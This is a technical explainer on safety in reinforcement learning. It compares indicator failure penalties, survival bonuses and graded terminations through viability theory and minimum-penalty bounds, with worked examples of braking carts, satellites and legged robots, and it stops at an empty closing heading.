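# Indicator Rewards and Smooth Risk Penalties for Keeping a Reinforcement Learning Agent in Viable States

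## Failure, viability and the ways to tell an agent about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from a numerical score, called the reward. The reward encodes what the designer wants. For example, a warehouse robot might earn a point for each parcel it delivers. Many tasks also have a requirement that the agent should not violate for any amount of reward, such as that the robot must never run into a person or that a drone must never hit the ground. A designer can write such a requirement into the reward as an indicator term, which changes value only when the agent crosses a boundary (a fixed penalty for a collision, for example), or as a smooth term, which grows as the agent gets closer to the boundary.

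Comparing indicator rewards with smooth risk penalties requires a measure of safety that depends on neither. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with systems under constraints, provides one. It identifies the states from which the agent can still avoid failure, whatever reward it is learning from.

### The decision problem

A state s is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a cart on a track, the state is its position and speed. An action a is what the agent does next, such as how hard it brakes. The system's dynamics map the pair (s, a) to the next state s′, sometimes with some randomness. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and this choice may also involve randomness. After each action, the agent receives a reward r(s, a).

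The agent tries to maximise the return, G, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. With γ = 0.9, it counts for less than 0.003%. Massiani, Heim and colleagues point out in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) that a late reward can still dominate if it is large enough. The agent's effective planning horizon therefore depends on the size of the rewards as well as on γ. The same holds for late punishments.

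The value function V(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can reach from s. When chance plays no part, it satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ].

An optimal agent therefore ranks its actions only by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states they lead to. It avoids danger only if this total is lower for dangerous actions than for safe ones.

### Failure and viability

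The failure set, F, contains the states that the agent must never enter. It is usually easy to specify, such as a wall, the floor or a forbidden temperature. Choosing an action at each step that does not lead into F is not enough to avoid failure. Massiani and colleagues explain that a system can reach a state outside F from which every continuation ends in F, and the agent soon has no action left that avoids it.

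The viability kernel, K, leaves such states out:

K = { s : at least one policy, started in s, keeps the system out of F for ever }.

A state outside K is unviable. An action is viable if the agent's current and next states are both in K. An agent that starts in K and takes only viable actions never fails. After one unviable action, the agent is certain to fail, though possibly many steps later.

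These notions come from the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, who set them out in a 1991 monograph. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) traces the theory to a 1976 attempt to express the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* mathematically. "Chance" became a rule that allows several futures from one state, and "necessity" became the requirement that the state stay inside a given set at every moment. The first chapter illustrates two starting points inside this set. Every future from the first point leaves the set in finite time, while the second has one future that stays inside and another that leaves. The theory also assigns each state the controls that keep it viable, which Aubin and colleagues call a regulation map. In reinforcement learning terms, this map lists the viable actions.

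*The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) proves that the kernel is the largest viable part of the allowed set, meaning that from each of its points at least one solution stays inside the kernel. It also proves that every solution starting in the rest of the allowed set, which Aubin calls a repeller, leaves the allowed set in finite time. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) shows the same division in a model of a lake and the farms beside it, where from some starting conditions even the most severe control cannot save both.

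Aubin also distinguishes viability from invariance. A set is viable if at least one solution from each point stays in it, and invariant if all of them do. Membership of K guarantees only that a safe policy exists, so an agent that acts badly can still fail, even from deep inside K.

### A cart and a wall

Take a cart at distance d from a wall, rolling towards it at speed v, with maximum braking b. Failure means reaching the wall while still moving. Under full braking the cart needs v/b seconds to stop, and in that time it covers

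v · (v/b) − ½ b (v/b)² = v²/(2b).

The cart is viable exactly when d ≥ v²/(2b). With b = 2 m/s² and v = 10 m/s, it needs 25 m to stop. At 20 m it has not crashed and may look safe, but it can no longer stop before the wall. The table shows two carts under full braking, starting 20 m and 30 m from the wall.

| Seconds of full braking | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Distance left, start at 20 m | Distance left, start at 30 m |
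|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 11 | 21 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | wall hit after 2.8 s | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | | 5 |

The first cart starts 5 m short of the distance it needs to stop and stays that far short until it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Braking delays the collision, which would otherwise happen after 2 seconds, but cannot prevent it.

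The second cart shows what a viable action is. Suppose the agent decides once per second. If the cart coasts for the first second, it arrives at 20 m still doing 10 m/s, which is the lost state of the first cart. Coasting from 30 m is therefore unviable, even though the cart doesn't fail during that second. Braking at 1 m/s² instead leaves the cart at 20.5 m with a speed of 9 m/s, just enough room for its stopping distance of 20.25 m. At 10 m/s, coasting for a second is viable only from 35 m or more, and at exactly 25 m only full braking is viable. In continuous time, the band between 25 and 35 m disappears. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* states that all controls are viable in the interior of the kernel and only some on its boundary. An agent that acts in steps has to become cautious before it reaches the boundary, and the longer its steps, the earlier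 it has to do so.

Roboticists call the lost states "inevitable collision states" or "the region of inevitable collision". In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) works through the example with unit braking and finds the same quadratic growth with speed, so a cart moving twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop. *Inevitable collision states* extends the idea to moving obstacles and to robots that see only part of their surroundings.

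### What the kernel is not

How much K differs from the complement of F depends on the system. LaValle notes that the two coincide for systems without drift, which stop as soon as the control stops. Momentum makes them differ, and so does geometry. His other example is a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of winding corridors. If the plane has no room to turn, K excludes the whole cave and every state outside it from which the plane can no longer avoid the entrance. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, studied two simple models of a running leg and found that actions which avoid an immediate fall were nearly always viable as well. A designer loses little by considering only F in a system like theirs, but doing so with a fast cart and weak brakes leads to failure.

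Heim and Spröwitz compute the kernel by starting from all state-action pairs that do not fail immediately and keeping the states that appear in at least one such pair. Then they delete every pair that leads out of the kept states, update the list of states, and repeat until nothing changes. Each pass removes states that are one step further from failure. For the cart with one-second steps, the starting list already excludes the state "4 m, 6 m/s", because even full braking hits the wall within the second. The first pass removes "11 m, 8 m/s", whose best action leads to that state, and the second pass removes "20 m, 10 m/s", whose best action leads to "11 m, 8 m/s".

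The method needs a grid over all states and actions, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Heim and Spröwitz used 800 by 800 points for a problem with one state variable and one action. In 2018 they estimated that the limit for more efficient approximations, which work for particular classes of systems, was six to ten dimensions. So in most practical problems the designer knows F but not K, which causes much of the difficulty of writing safety into a reward.

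A designer who cannot find K may settle for a smaller set that is controlled-invariant, meaning that from each of its states some action leads back into the set. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) gives the kernel as the union of all controlled-invariant sets within the allowed region, so any one of them approximates it from inside. For the cart, a cautious engineer might assume half the real braking power and require d ≥ v²/2, which is 50 m at 10 m/s. The cart can keep to this rule forever, but the rule also forbids many safe states.

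However, an agent cannot necessarily stay inside an arbitrary subset of K. The set "at least 25 m away and no faster than 10 m/s" lies inside K, yet a cart exactly 25 m away that is moving at all must leave it at once. A control barrier function is a function whose sign marks a safe set that some action can always preserve. Massiani and colleagues note that engineers typically use these functions to guard a conservative subset of the kernel, and that finding a subset that can be preserved is often hard.

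A basin of attraction contains the states from which a system under one fixed rule, or with no control at all, settles into a particular rest point or cycle. The basin changes with the rule, whereas the kernel K depends on the dynamics and the failure set. In Heim and Spröwitz's model of running, a leg that always lands at the same angle has stable gaits only for a narrow range of angles, and a strong enough push takes the runner out of the basin, after which it eventually falls. If the runner can choose a new angle before each landing, it can recover from many states outside the basin. Heim and Spröwitz also compared a leg with a linear spring to one with a nonlinear spring. Both had the same viable states, but the nonlinear leg had many more viable actions, which gives a learner more room for error that K alone does not capture.

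### Chance, and a limit on expected cost

The discussion so far assumes that the result of each action is certain. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) uses the natural extension to random dynamics, in which a state is viable if some policy avoids failure with probability one. This condition is strict. Suppose the cart's brakes have a one in a thousand chance of failing each second, independently of other seconds. A long enough run of brake failures is then possible from any distance, so the cart is viable only when it is standing still.

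A constrained Markov decision process allows a stated amount of risk in such cases. An ordinary Markov decision process is the problem described above, with states, actions, a reward, a discount factor and dynamics in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit η. The goal is to find the policy that maximises the expected sum of γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) while keeping the expected sum of γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) at or below η. If the cost is 1 on entering F and 0 otherwise, and the run ends there, the second expected sum is the discounted risk, ρ. A run that fails at step T contributes γᵀ to this expectation, and a run that never fails contributes zero. Massiani and colleagues show that strict safety is the special case η = 0. When η is positive, the discount matters because ρ is not the probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, for example,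 a policy that is certain to crash at step 500 has a discounted risk of about 0.007 and satisfies a limit of 0.01.

### Where safety can enter

A designer can put the requirement in the reward by subtracting something when the cart crashes or comes close. The designer can instead leave the reward alone and state the requirement as a constraint, which calls for an algorithm that can handle constrained problems. A third option is a safety filter, a mechanism outside the policy that overrides the agent's choice, for instance by applying full brakes whenever the next action would take the cart below its stopping distance. Such a filter requires K, or a controlled-invariant part of it, whereas a penalty for crashing requires only F and works with any standard learning algorithm. That convenience explains much of the appeal of using the reward. The approach also has some theoretical support, since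 Massiani and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how soon failure follows, a large enough finite penalty makes the optimal policy safe.

The designer must also choose the form of the penalty term. An indicator on F is zero until the agent fails, so it does not change the ranking of safe policies. For the cart, though, the penalty can arrive up to 2.8 seconds after failure became unavoidable, and learning has to trace it back to the action that mattered. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues observe that this indicator is always available, and that more elaborate terms can penalise unviable states earlier and so reduce the penalty required. A smooth term applies earlier still, while the cart is viable, but it needs a measure of danger. Distance to the wall is the obvious measure, but it can mislead. A penalty that rises as this distance shrinks is larger for a cart parked 1 m away,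 which is safe forever, than for one 20 m away moving towards the wall at 10 m/s, which can no longer avoid hitting it. The designer therefore has to decide whether the term should switch on at a boundary or rise towards it, and in either case where the boundary should lie when K is unknown.

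## Indicator terms: failure penalties, survival bonuses and terminations

An indicator term depends only on whether the current state lies in a given set. The function 1_F(s) is 1 when s is in the failure set F and 0 otherwise, and T is the step at which the agent enters F. The table lists the common ways to build this function into a task when the run ends at failure.

| Form | What the agent receives at each step | Contribution to the return if failure comes at step T |
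|---|---|---|
| Failure penalty | r − p · 1_F(s) | −p γᵀ |
| Survival bonus | r + b until failure, then nothing | b (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) |
| Termination without penalty | r until failure, then nothing | none, but the agent loses all rewards from step T on |
| Indicator cost | r, with a separate cost 1_F(s) | none; the separate cost sums to γᵀ |
| Tiered indicator | r − p₁ · 1_A(s) − p₂ · 1_F(s), where A is a zone around F | −p₂ γᵀ, and −p₁ γᵗ for each step t spent in A |

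The indicator cost does not change the reward, and it affects learning only if the algorithm enforces a limit on it, as in a constrained Markov decision process. The other forms all change the return and are more closely related than they look.

### A bonus for surviving is a penalty for failing

An agent that enters F at step T has collected the bonus b at steps 0 to T − 1. The sum of these bonuses is

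b + γb + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γᵀ · b/(1 − γ).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. The second term equals the amount that a failure penalty of p = b/(1 − γ) would subtract. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of b = 1 per step is equivalent to a failure penalty of 100. When the dynamics are random, the expected bonus is b(1 − ρ)/(1 − γ), where ρ is the discounted risk, so the bonus is still equivalent to a penalty of b/(1 − γ).

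The equivalence depends on the run ending at failure. If the agent instead continues after failure and misses the bonus only while it is inside F, it receives b − b · 1_F(s) at each step, which amounts to a penalty of b for every step in F. The same bonus of one point is then equivalent to a penalty of 1 instead of 100. As Massiani and colleagues note in *Safe Value Functions*, a fixed penalty must in this case also outweigh whatever reward the agent can earn after failing.

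Time limits weaken the bonus too. If training episodes stop after 1,000 steps and the algorithm treats that as the true end, an agent that fails at step 990 loses only ten bonuses, with a discounted value of 9.6 at that step. A failure penalty of 100, by contrast, keeps its full size until the last step.

Every policy that never fails collects the same total bonus, so the bonus alone gives an agent no reason to stand still instead of working, but other parts of the objective can. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, with a survival bonus and a failure penalty of 500. They also rewarded the agent for keeping its choice of actions random (entropy regularisation). As they increased this extra reward, training produced some agents that hopped forward and others that stood still and collected the bonus. Milosevic, Franz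 and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar problem with simulated humans whose reward is 1 minus muscular effort. Without limits on the gait, including its speed, the best policy is not to walk, because standing takes less effort and earns the same bonus.

### When failing pays

Termination without a penalty deters failure only through the reward the agent gives up. If the agent could still have earned V by continuing, ending the run has the same effect as a failure penalty of V. A warehouse robot that crashes loses 50 points if it expected to earn 50 more from deliveries, but only 2 if it expected 2 more. The deterrent is therefore weakest in states where the agent has little left to gain, which may not be the states where failure does the least harm.

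With negative rewards, V is negative and termination becomes a relief. Designers often charge −1 per step so that the agent hurries to its goal. Take γ = 0.99 and an agent that cannot reach the goal, or has not yet learned how. Surviving for ever costs it 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Failing after 10 steps costs (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/0.01 = 9.6, so failure is by far the better choice. A penalty p reverses this if

(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + p γᵀ > 1/(1 − γ).

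Moving the first term to the right and dividing by γᵀ gives p > 1/(1 − γ) = 100 for every T. By the equivalence above, a survival bonus has the same effect once it exceeds 1, which makes the reward per step positive.

The break-even penalty is the discounted cost of the rest of the task. For an agent that knows a safe route to the goal in 30 more steps, that cost is 26, and a penalty of 27 is enough to keep it from failing immediately. If the agent sees no way to finish, the break-even penalty is the full 100. A longer planning horizon raises this further, to 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Massiani and colleagues point out more generally that a longer horizon can encourage failure when rewards inside the viability kernel can be negative.

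A recent robotics experiment happens to sit on this break-even point. Deflesselle, Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework*, trained a simulated 100 kg rover to reach a target near an obstacle. The rover steers with all four wheels but cannot turn on the spot, so it must sometimes drive away from the target to line up with it. A reward based on distance would punish such detours, and they used indicators instead:

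- −1 for each step away from the target and +1 at the target
- −10 when the rover is within 5 cm of the obstacle
- −100 when it leaves its 8 m square workspace, which ends the episode

The discount factor is 0.99. If the learning algorithm treats leaving the workspace as a true end of the episode, a rover that leaves at any step receives a total discounted penalty of 100, the same as one that stays inside and never finds the target. The rover still does better by reaching the target. If the algorithm instead treats leaving as an interruption and adds an estimate of the value that would have followed, the rover does not escape later penalties by leaving.

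The tiers are also less clearly ranked than their sizes suggest, since the rover receives −10 at every step in the margin but −100 only once, for leaving the workspace. At 40 decisions per second, 11 steps in the margin take about a quarter of a second and bring a total penalty of 105, more than the penalty for leaving the workspace. Contact has no separate tier, so a collision brings the same penalty per step as passing the obstacle at a distance of 4 cm.

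The trained rover reached 97% of the targets in the training configuration and 95% in a new one, compared with 29% and 24% for an earlier method. Deflesselle and colleagues also changed the learning algorithm and relabelled failed attempts as successes at reaching other targets, so the gain cannot be credited to the indicators alone. They report success rates, distance errors and path efficiency, but don't separately report collisions or time spent near the obstacle.

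### Which set to mark

An indicator of F penalizes the agent when it fails, while an indicator of unviable states penalizes it as soon as failure becomes unavoidable. If the cart from the previous section coasts from 30 m at 10 m/s, it leaves the viability kernel after half a second, at 25 m. If it coasts for another half-second and then brakes fully, it hits the wall about 3.3 seconds after leaving the kernel. At 40 decisions per second, that is 131 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash penalty of 100 is worth only about 27 when the cart leaves the kernel, since 0.99¹³¹ is about 0.27. A penalty for leaving the kernel would count in full, immediately after the action that caused it.

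Massiani and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb: where one unviable state leads to another, penalise the one that occurs first. Designers who do not know the whole kernel may still know parts of it, and a definition in *Viability of Future Actions* makes clear how they can use this partial knowledge. Massiani and colleagues take any cost c(s, a) that is never negative and form its discounted sum along a trajectory,

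ρ(s, π) = c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …

They call the cost c a dynamic indicator of F if, for every state s in the viability kernel, the expected value of ρ(s, π) is positive exactly when the policy π is unsafe from s. Whether a cost meets this condition does not depend on γ.

The cost must therefore be zero for every viable action, because some safe policy takes that action and must incur no cost. It must also be positive somewhere on every path from the kernel into F. Indicators of F and of all unviable states both meet these requirements, and a designer can also choose a set between the two. For example, an engineer who knows only that the cart cannot stop from 10 m/s within 5 m of the wall can add such states to the indicator of F. The result is still a dynamic indicator, and it penalizes some unavoidable failures earlier.

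An indicator that marks too many states no longer meets the definition. The cautious rule d ≥ v²/2 requires 50 m at 10 m/s, so an indicator based on it would penalize a cart moving at that speed 40 m from the wall, even though the cart can still stop with 15 m to spare. The agent might then give up task reward to avoid a harmless state. The rover's 5 cm margin also marks too many states, since passing an obstacle at 4 cm is not a collision. A penalty on the margin is a proper indicator only if the designer includes the margin in the failure set and accepts the smaller kernel that results.

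The definition specifies where the cost c may be positive, but not how large it is. For the cart, c could be the speed of impact, or the number of metres by which the stopping distance exceeds the distance left. Both are dynamic indicators and stay at zero until failure is certain, but their positive values vary, unlike those of the terms in the table.

### Constraints as Terminations

Walking robots face dozens of limits at once, on joint torques, contact forces and body angles among others. A strict termination rule would end the run whenever the robot exceeds any of them. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", replace the strict rule with a probability. Let eᵢ be the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it respects the limit. The termination probability at each step is

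δ = max over i of [ qᵢ · min(eᵢ/mᵢ, 1) ].

Here mᵢ is a running average of the largest excess in recent training data, and qᵢ is a cap that the designer chooses. The agent then maximises the expected sum of

γᵗ (1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁) … (1 − δₜ) rₜ.

Each violation scales down the current reward and all later ones. The simulated robot keeps moving because the termination occurs only in the learning algorithm's calculations. In code, the designer multiplies each reward by 1 − δ and passes δ to the algorithm in place of the usual yes-or-no signal for whether an episode has ended.

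Suppose the torque limit is 3 Nm, the largest recent excess is 2 Nm and the cap is 0.25. A torque of 3.5 Nm gives δ = 0.25 × 0.5/2 = 0.0625, so the robot loses about 6% of its present and future reward. If it holds that torque for ten steps, the ten factors of 0.9375 multiply to 0.52, and the loss grows to almost half.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with more than 60 individual constraints. They set the cap to 1 for knee and body collisions and for foot contact forces, which they call hard constraints. For the others, the soft constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground in simulation, the policies earned an average reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Their own version of N-P3O, another constrained algorithm, earned 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. Terminating at any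 violation earned no reward, and neither did setting every cap to 1, probably because an untrained robot always violates some constraint and so receives no reward to learn from.

They then ran the policies on the real robot over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body, with ten attempts per obstacle for each of four training runs. The robot succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When they expressed the walking task itself as a constraint, success rose to 90.6% and violations to 1.7%. In a third version, constraints on walking style, such as keeping the body level, stayed active on rough ground, where the main method switches them off. Success fell to 34.4% because these constraints marked states that the task needs, since a robot cannot climb a platform without tilting. The violation figures all concern torque, a soft constraint, so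 they do not directly measure how well the hard constraints held.

δ is zero until the robot crosses a limit, however close it comes. Unlike a pure indicator, δ then grows with the excess, which gives the learner a signal for returning within the limit. The limits are also set well short of permanent damage such as a burnt-out motor, so a robot can exceed 3 Nm and recover. The term therefore acts only after the robot violates the torque limit, but it still gives a graded warning before the damage that the limit is meant to prevent.

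Even a cap of 1 does not always restore the strict rule. A collision either happens or does not, so it ends the reward stream completely, but a foot force slightly above its 50 N limit gives only a small δ because the formula still divides the excess by mᵢ. As the robot improves during training, mᵢ shrinks and the same excess gives a larger δ.

Later papers, including *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) and *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), use the formula unchanged. The latter presents the formula's maximum as an advantage because it lets designers add constraints without retuning the old ones. But the maximum also means that a robot already violating one constraint badly receives no extra penalty for violating others less badly.

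Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, describe soft constraints as strong preferences and expect some violations to remain after training. A violation removes the fraction δ of the agent's present and future reward, so the best policy will still violate a limit whenever it gains more than it loses.

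They also found the incentive to end early within a single step. Designers commonly penalize high power use or jerky movement by subtracting small amounts from the reward. When a violation gives δ = 0.5, the factor 1 − δ turns a deduction of 2 into a deduction of 1, and at δ = 1 the deduction disappears, so violating a constraint reduces these penalties. They instead write each such term as a bounded reward that is never negative, for example one that is high when power use is low. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, under lunar gravity. The robot placed its hand within 3.22 cm of the target on average and violated no hard constraint. Its time in violation of soft constraints fell by up to a factor of ten compared with an unconstrained policy.

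Milosevic and colleagues supply the theory behind the remedy. They treat the discount factor as a chance of 1 − γ that the run stops at each step, and they write α = 1 − δ for the probability of surviving a step's violations. Adding a constant κ to every reward then raises the agent's objective by

κ/(1 − γ) × (probability of surviving until the run stops).

For a strict indicator, where α is always 0 or 1, that probability is 1 − ρ and the expression is the survival bonus derived earlier. The same relation holds for graded terminations. The rewards −f and 1 − f both discourage effort f and differ only by a constant, but under termination −f rewards ending early, while 1 − f includes a survival bonus of 1.

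In their own method, α = exp(−λ × total violation), so simultaneous violations add up, rather than only the largest one counting. They tested it on three simulated humans with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, with limits on speed, ground forces, joint torques and muscle use. On all three models, the gaits matched human recordings about as well as a specialised method's, with scores within two percentage points. On the largest model, the best result came after 21 million steps instead of 90 million, though from only three training runs.

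Results were less consistent on Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks that limit the total cost of a run. On CarButton, a driving task, versions with a fixed λ either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of their reward. Milosevic and colleagues prove that total cost can grow without bound while survival probability stays the same. They also state that a low α discourages an action without ruling it out.

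## How large a failure penalty must be

With γ = 0.99, an agent that loses 1 point per step and cannot finish its task needs a failure penalty above 100 to keep it from failing on purpose. The threshold varies by task, but Massiani and colleagues prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, under certain conditions, there is a finite p* such that any failure penalty above p* makes the optimal policy safe. This policy also earns as much task reward as any safe policy can. Optimisation theorists call such a penalty exact because, above a finite size, it gives the same solutions as the constraint it replaces.

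### The argument for a finite penalty

The proof rests on these premises:

- The dynamics are deterministic, so the state and the action fix the next state.
- The reward has an upper and a lower limit. Since γ is below 1, every return is then finite.
- The agent starts in the viability kernel K. Its run ends when it enters the failure set F, and it collects nothing afterwards.
- At least one policy attains the highest penalised return.
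- There is a number N such that every policy, from every unviable state, enters F within N steps.

With a failure penalty p, the agent maximises its return minus pρ, where ρ is the discounted risk. A safe policy has ρ = 0, so the penalty does not change its score.

Now take a policy that starts in K and eventually fails. At some point it takes an unviable action. A second policy can copy it up to that point and then take viable actions for ever. Both collect the same rewards until they part, so the second policy does better if

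r_out + γ V_out < r_in + γ V_in.

Here r_out is the highest reward for any unviable action, and r_in is the lowest reward for any viable action. V_out is the highest penalised value of any unviable state, and V_in is the lowest value of any viable state when the agent follows the best safe policy. Apart from the rewards of a single step, the condition requires every unviable state to be worth less than every viable one. If it holds, every unsafe policy scores lower than some safe policy, so the optimal policy is safe. Since the penalty doesn't change the scores of safe policies, the optimal policy is also the safe policy that does best at the task.

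A large enough penalty always makes the condition true. An agent in an unviable state enters F within N steps whatever it does, so the penalty costs it at least pγᴺ. If R is the highest reward available outside K, then

V_out ≤ R (1 − γᴺ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − pγᴺ.

Raising p lowers the right-hand side without limit, while V_in does not depend on p at all. Putting this bound into the condition and solving for p gives

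p* = [ R (1 − γᴺ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_in ] · γ⁻ᴺ.

The first term in the brackets is the most reward an agent can collect on its way to failure. The second is the extra reward it may gain on the step that takes it out of K. The third is the value of staying safe in the worst viable state. If that value is negative, subtracting it raises p*. The factor γ⁻ᴺ offsets the discounting of a penalty that arrives N steps late.

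If all rewards outside K are negative, R must be set to zero, because an agent that fails early stops receiving them. The formula can then give a larger penalty than necessary. For example, with a reward of −1 at every step, γ = 0.99 and N = 50, V_in is −100 and p* is 100 × 0.99⁻⁵⁰, or about 165, although a penalty just above 100 is enough. The condition behind the formula is also strict, because it compares the best of all unviable states with the worst of all viable states, even if no action leads from one to the other.

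N and V_in both depend on K, so a designer can rarely calculate p*. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the formula mainly to show what makes the required penalty grow.

### A failure that pays before it happens

The delay before failure matters most. A robot that overloads its motor, for example, may work faster until the motor burns out. Let staying safe be worth 0, and let the unsafe option pay 1 point per step for T steps before the agent fails. The unsafe option then returns

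(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) − pγᵀ,

which is negative only if

p > (γ⁻ᵀ − 1)/(1 − γ).

If the designer could apply the penalty at the moment the agent leaves K, the factor γᵀ would disappear from the last term, and any p above (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) would be large enough. The table compares the minimum penalties for the two timings. Its last row uses the 131 steps the coasting cart takes to hit the wall after leaving K.

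| Steps until failure | Charged at failure, γ = 0.9 | Charged on leaving K, γ = 0.9 | Charged at failure, γ = 0.99 | Charged on leaving K, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 1,930 | 9.9 | 65 | 39.5 |
| 131 | 9.9 million | 10.0 | 273 | 73 |

The general formula gives almost the same numbers. For 10 steps at γ = 0.9, it gives 19.7 instead of 18.7 because it also allows for a reward on the step where the agent fails.

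A penalty applied on leaving K never has to exceed 1/(1 − γ) in this example, since the unsafe option's total reward cannot exceed that. The penalty needed at failure has no such limit. At γ = 0.9 the factor γ⁻ᵀ doubles about every 7 steps, and at γ = 0.99 about every 69. Massiani and colleagues connect this to the engineering advice to "fail fast". The designer needs a larger penalty to deter an agent that can delay an inevitable failure for a long time.

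The required penalty depends on the time to failure relative to the agent's planning horizon, so changing the decision rate can make a previously sufficient penalty too small. If the cart decides 80 times per second instead of 40 and the designer leaves γ at 0.99, the delay before failure becomes 262 steps and the required penalty rises from 273 to about 1,290. Raising γ to about 0.995 keeps the horizon the same in seconds and γ⁻ᵀ at 3.7.

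Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived nearly the same condition independently. They charge an amount C at every step after failure instead of a single sum, and they show that the agent prefers safe actions if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where H is the longest possible time to failure and r_max and r_min are the limits of the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 this reduces to C > γ⁻ᴴ − 1. Charged for ever, C adds up to C/(1 − γ), which matches the single penalty in the example above.

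Their algorithm learns several models of the dynamics from data and uses them to simulate 10 steps ahead. It recalculates the penalty C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far, so the designer does not have to guess it. They tested it on four simulated robots that had to move forward. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth had to keep its head off the ground. The algorithm performed about as well as several safe learning methods that do not predict future states, with far fewer failures.

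Thomas and colleagues also extend the guarantee to imperfect models. The model must output a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent must plan for the worst state in the set. If some action still scores at least r_min/(1 − γ), the lowest possible return from staying safe for ever, the action the agent chooses is safe. The good experimental results come from a version of the method that the proof does not cover. In that version, they averaged over their models because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious and hampered exploration.

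### Task rewards that make failure attractive

The required penalty also depends on the task reward, and Massiani and colleagues measured by how much in a simple satellite model. The state is the satellite's distance from the planet and its speed towards or away from it. A thruster pushes the satellite inwards or outwards, with one decision per second. The satellite fails if its distance drops below 1, where it crashes, or exceeds 15, where it loses radio contact. They put the states on a 401 by 301 grid, set γ to 0.6 and computed the value function directly for several rewards.

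The first reward was 1 at the target, which was a resting point at distance 10, and 0 everywhere else. A failure penalty of 1 was enough, and any positive penalty would have been, because an agent on its way to failure cannot collect this reward and so has no incentive to leave the kernel.

The second reward gave 1 point whenever the satellite was within 1 unit of the target distance, regardless of its speed. Designers often choose rewards like this because they give the learner more frequent feedback. But a satellite speeding through that range towards a crash also collects points, and the required penalty rose to 111.

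A third reward subtracted 1 point for moving at a speed of 2 or more, and also subtracted the square of the thrust. A satellite that could still avoid crashing lost points for its speed and for braking, while a crash would have ended these losses. The required penalty was 136.

Both increases come from positive rewards outside K or negative rewards inside it. Positive rewards inside K never raise p*, and neither do negative rewards outside it. A designer who knows only part of K can therefore put positive rewards in that part. For a cart that has to reach a loading bay beside a wall, rewarding it for being near the bay *and* slow enough to stop is safer than rewarding proximity alone.

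When p exceeds p*, some threshold separates the values of viable states from those of unviable ones, so a designer who specified only F can also use the trained value function to identify the kernel K. The gap may be tiny, though. With the first reward and p = 1, the threshold must lie between −0.0054 and 0. If failure is ten steps away when the satellite leaves the kernel, the penalty contributes only −0.6¹⁰, or about −0.006, to the value at that point. A learned estimate may not be accurate enough to resolve such a small difference, although an exact calculation can.

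Discounting greatly inflates the required penalty. Raising γ lowers it, but only up to a point if staying safe reduces the agent's reward. Massiani and colleagues solve an example by hand in which a robot drives along a shelf. It loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, and it gains 1 point per second while falling off the near edge. Crossing the shelf takes 5 seconds and the fall lasts 1 second. The example uses continuous time, so a planning horizon τ replaces γ, and a reward τ seconds away counts for 37% of its full value. By their formula, which is exact for this robot, the required penalty falls from 59 at τ = 0.2 seconds to 4.2 at τ = 1.5 seconds, then rises to 5.4 at τ = 10 seconds and approaches 6 as the horizon grows. Without discounting, a robot at the edge loses 5 points by crossing the shelf or gains 1 by falling, so the penalty must exceed 6.

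### When the premises do not hold

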